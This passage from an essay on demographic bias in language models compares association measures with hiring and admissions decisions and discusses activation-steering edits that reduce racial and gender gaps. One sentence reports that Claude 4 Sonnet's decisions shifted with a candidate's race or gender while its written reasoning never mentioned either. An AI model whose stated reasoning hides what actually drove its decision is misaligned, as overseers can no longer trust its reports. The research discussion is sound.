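The two measures often concerned different biases, which was part of the problem. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words for both measures. Correlations on WinoBias were then moderate to high, but those for hate speech stayed close to zero. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the internal measure came from a different dataset than the task. So an internal measure may predict decisions when it comes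 from the same texts, as v did in the mortgage study, but researchers can't assume it will predict them on another task.

Fixed word embeddings are also a poor analogy for a chatbot. They were only the input to a second system, which could learn from its own training data to ignore a bias or add to it. Gemma itself uses the measured vectors to produce its answer.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) also found a gap between associations and decisions in newer models. Each of eight models divided 100 points among possible levels of university prestige and types of secondary school for people with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the high-status options 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The smallest difference was 6 points, in GPT-5.4 Nano.

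The same eight models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changed. In five models, including Gemini, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than 0.1 standard deviations. Only Llama 4 Maverick, which had the second-weakest association, showed a nominally significant effect, and it was under 0.1 standard deviations.

Across the eight models, the strength of the association correlated at 0.20 with the size of the decision effect. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.79. The decision effects were also so small that there was little for the associations to predict. The main test gave models relevant evidence and explicit weights for combining it, so a surname had little chance to affect the decision. Abdullah X also tried a version without the weights, and no difference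 between elite and common surnames remained significant after correction for multiple tests. He measured associations by asking the models, not from their internal vectors, so the study is only indirect evidence about features.

### Adding realistic details

The best evidence that fair answers can mislead comes from hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether models would offer interviews based on résumés that differed in the candidate's apparent race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In a simple version of the task, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percent in all four open models.

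The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percent. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 percent. Asking for written reasoning before the decision removed the gap in these three models, but it came back when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

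The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description, but the gaps stayed about the same. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no mention of either in its reasoning.

To reduce the gaps in the open models, they edited the models' vectors. For each attribute they found a direction u from a separate set of artificial examples, along with the midpoint b between the two groups on that direction. At every layer and token, they then replaced the vector h with:

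h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

After this edit, every candidate has the same position, b, along u. The gaps fell below 2.5 percent in every case and usually below 1 percent. The edit also worked when the résumé suggested race only through membership in a college's alumni group, such as Morehouse or Emory. Most models lost little general knowledge, although Gemma 3 12B's MMLU score fell by 3.7 points.

This is much stronger evidence about ordinary use than the mortgage experiment, because Karvonen and Marks removed a difference of natural size instead of multiplying it by 40, and unequal decisions became nearly equal. But the method doesn't always work so well. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) compressed the gender direction in models that recommend products or content, and differences in the recommendations didn't shrink correspondingly.

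Gemma 3 12B was tested in both the hiring study and the mortgage study. Steering it towards the Black average made it deny mortgages, but in the hiring study, realistic prompts brought out a bias in favour of Black applicants. These results don't strictly conflict, because the tasks differ and the hiring prompts included warnings about discrimination. Still, anyone who used the steering result to decide which group needed protection in hiring would have chosen the wrong one.

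### Two uses of the word "bias"

Fuentes and Mueller call a model biased if attributes such as race, gender or income influence its internal estimate of a person's ability, whether or not its answer changes. They found such influences along their expertise direction. Gemma 2 2B, for example, placed users who described themselves as White or Black further towards "expert" than those who described themselves as Hispanic or Asian. The reading level of the models' answers hardly changed with race or gender, but it did change with income.

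Their case is stronger than the mortgage study's in one respect. The expertise direction came from sentences about competence, so a difference along it is about how the model rates a person. The vector v came from names, so it contains everything that differs between the two lists, including the names themselves. Steering Gemma 2 2B along the expertise direction raised the share of applicants hired from 49.6 percent to 74.6 percent, and steering it the opposite way lowered the share to 24.8 percent. However, reading level is a narrow test of whether answers are equal, because two answers can have the same reading level even if one is more patronising or leaves out a useful option.

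On the opposing view, a difference in representation does not by itself wrong anyone. An applicant who gets the same decision with the same confidence has no obvious complaint about a different vector at layer 24. Some legitimate uses, such as translation and medicine, also require a model to distinguish people by gender or race. Labroo and colleagues similarly conclude that encoding an attribute is not in itself evidence of bias. A classifier could tell men from women with 85 percent accuracy using vectors from their grader that processes audio, but that grader's sensitivity for gender was 1.02, almost exactly the value for no effect.

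A model that represents race less can even be more biased. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training that makes a model safer and more helpful. The training reduced explicit racial bias but made the model more likely to associate the word "black" with guilt and weapons when it was unclear whether the word meant a race or a colour. According to the study, this happened because the model had begun to treat the word as a colour, so its safeguards against racism no longer applied.

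Those who worry about latent bias can reply that an audit covers only a few of the prompts a model will encounter. A bank would be right to worry about a loan officer who privately thought Black applicants were worse risks, even if all his past decisions were fair. But an officer who only notices that a name is more common among Black Americans has done nothing wrong. The mortgage study shows that Gemma distinguishes names by their association with race, but not that it associates Black names with bad loans. A vector that changes the decision only at many times its normal size could do so for other reasons.

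The hiring results don't settle the dispute because both sides can cite them as support. A simple test did not reveal the bias, as the first view predicts, but Karvonen and Marks found it by looking at decisions, as supporters of the second recommend. Both views give reason to test models on more realistic prompts.

The two views differ on what to do with a model that passes those tests but still has internal differences. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require developers to show that injecting a demographic vector doesn't systematically change decisions. Such a rule would be hard to apply without a limit on the vector's strength, because a strong enough vector can change almost any model's answers. Llama 3.1 might pass only because it stopped answering the question before its decisions changed. A more useful rule would set the vector's strength to match the internal difference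 that changing a name produces, and require developers to measure its effect in many realistic contexts.
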